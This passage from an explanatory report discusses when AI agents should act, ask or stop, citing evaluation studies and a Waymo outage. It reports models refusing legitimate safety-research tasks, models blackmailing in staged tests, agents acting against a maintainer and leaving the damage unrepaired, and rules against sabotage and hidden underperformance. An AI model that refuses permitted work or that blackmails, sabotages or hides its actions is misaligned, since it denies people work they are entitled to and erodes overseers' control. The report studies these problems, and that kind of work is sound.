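The agent asked questions more often on harder tasks, which is consistent with a useful habit of asking. But a complex task is not necessarily unfamiliar, and the data do not show whether the agent paused at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges this, and adds that some questions may have been unnecessary and that a planning feature in the product may have prompted others. The company also trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so the pauses are at least partly learned.

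Most agents also work under some supervision. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude made these estimates and had access to each action but not always to the surrounding system, so it could not always distinguish a real payment from a test.

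The staged results are compatible with a low average risk, because most work doesn't involve a blocked route, an enemy or a way to cheat. An agent could behave well in nearly all of its work and still respond badly in the rare situation that has all three.

### Rules that favour caution

Developers have also written caution into the instructions they give their models. Claude's Constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, asks for special care before destructive actions, because that is usually when a person's confirmation is most worth waiting for. Since waiting slows work down, it also suggests that an agent look for ways to ask its question while continuing with other tasks, or to make its choices easy to reverse.

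Some of its rules apply directly to the staged laboratory. As Lynch and colleagues quote them, they forbid the model to sabotage its work, secretly hold back effort, or deceive the people it works for, and they require it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks anyone is watching. These rules allow an agent to refuse to run an experiment but not to pretend to run it.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on such rules, using documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% of runs to 19%. The improvement carried over to a kind of situation very different from the training documents. The researchers expected to need more documents to reduce the rate further.

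Another weakness of a rule to be careful when unsure is that it depends on the agent noticing a reason for doubt. The rule could have helped when Replit's agent saw unexpected results, but it would have done little for the agent that was sure its new folder existed, or for one that had already convinced itself that a real person was simulated.

### When stopping does harm

Each replay of the July attack began after the agent had already acted against the maintainer, and models that stopped usually left those actions in place. Stopping prevented further steps but did not withdraw the earlier actions or warn the maintainer, so an agent in that position also needs to repair the damage or tell someone about it.

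Refusing can also hold back useful work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused safety research tasks. These refusals would get a perfect score if only harmful actions were counted, but a laboratory that relied on the models would have got less safety research done.

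Driverless cars, which face the same choice between acting and asking as language model agents, provide a clearer case. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requested confirmation at once that replies were delayed. The waiting cars added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

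Each car's request was reasonable on its own. The policy depended on someone being free to answer, which was normally the case. But the power cut put many cars in the same unusual situation at once, when the people answering their requests had the least time for each one.
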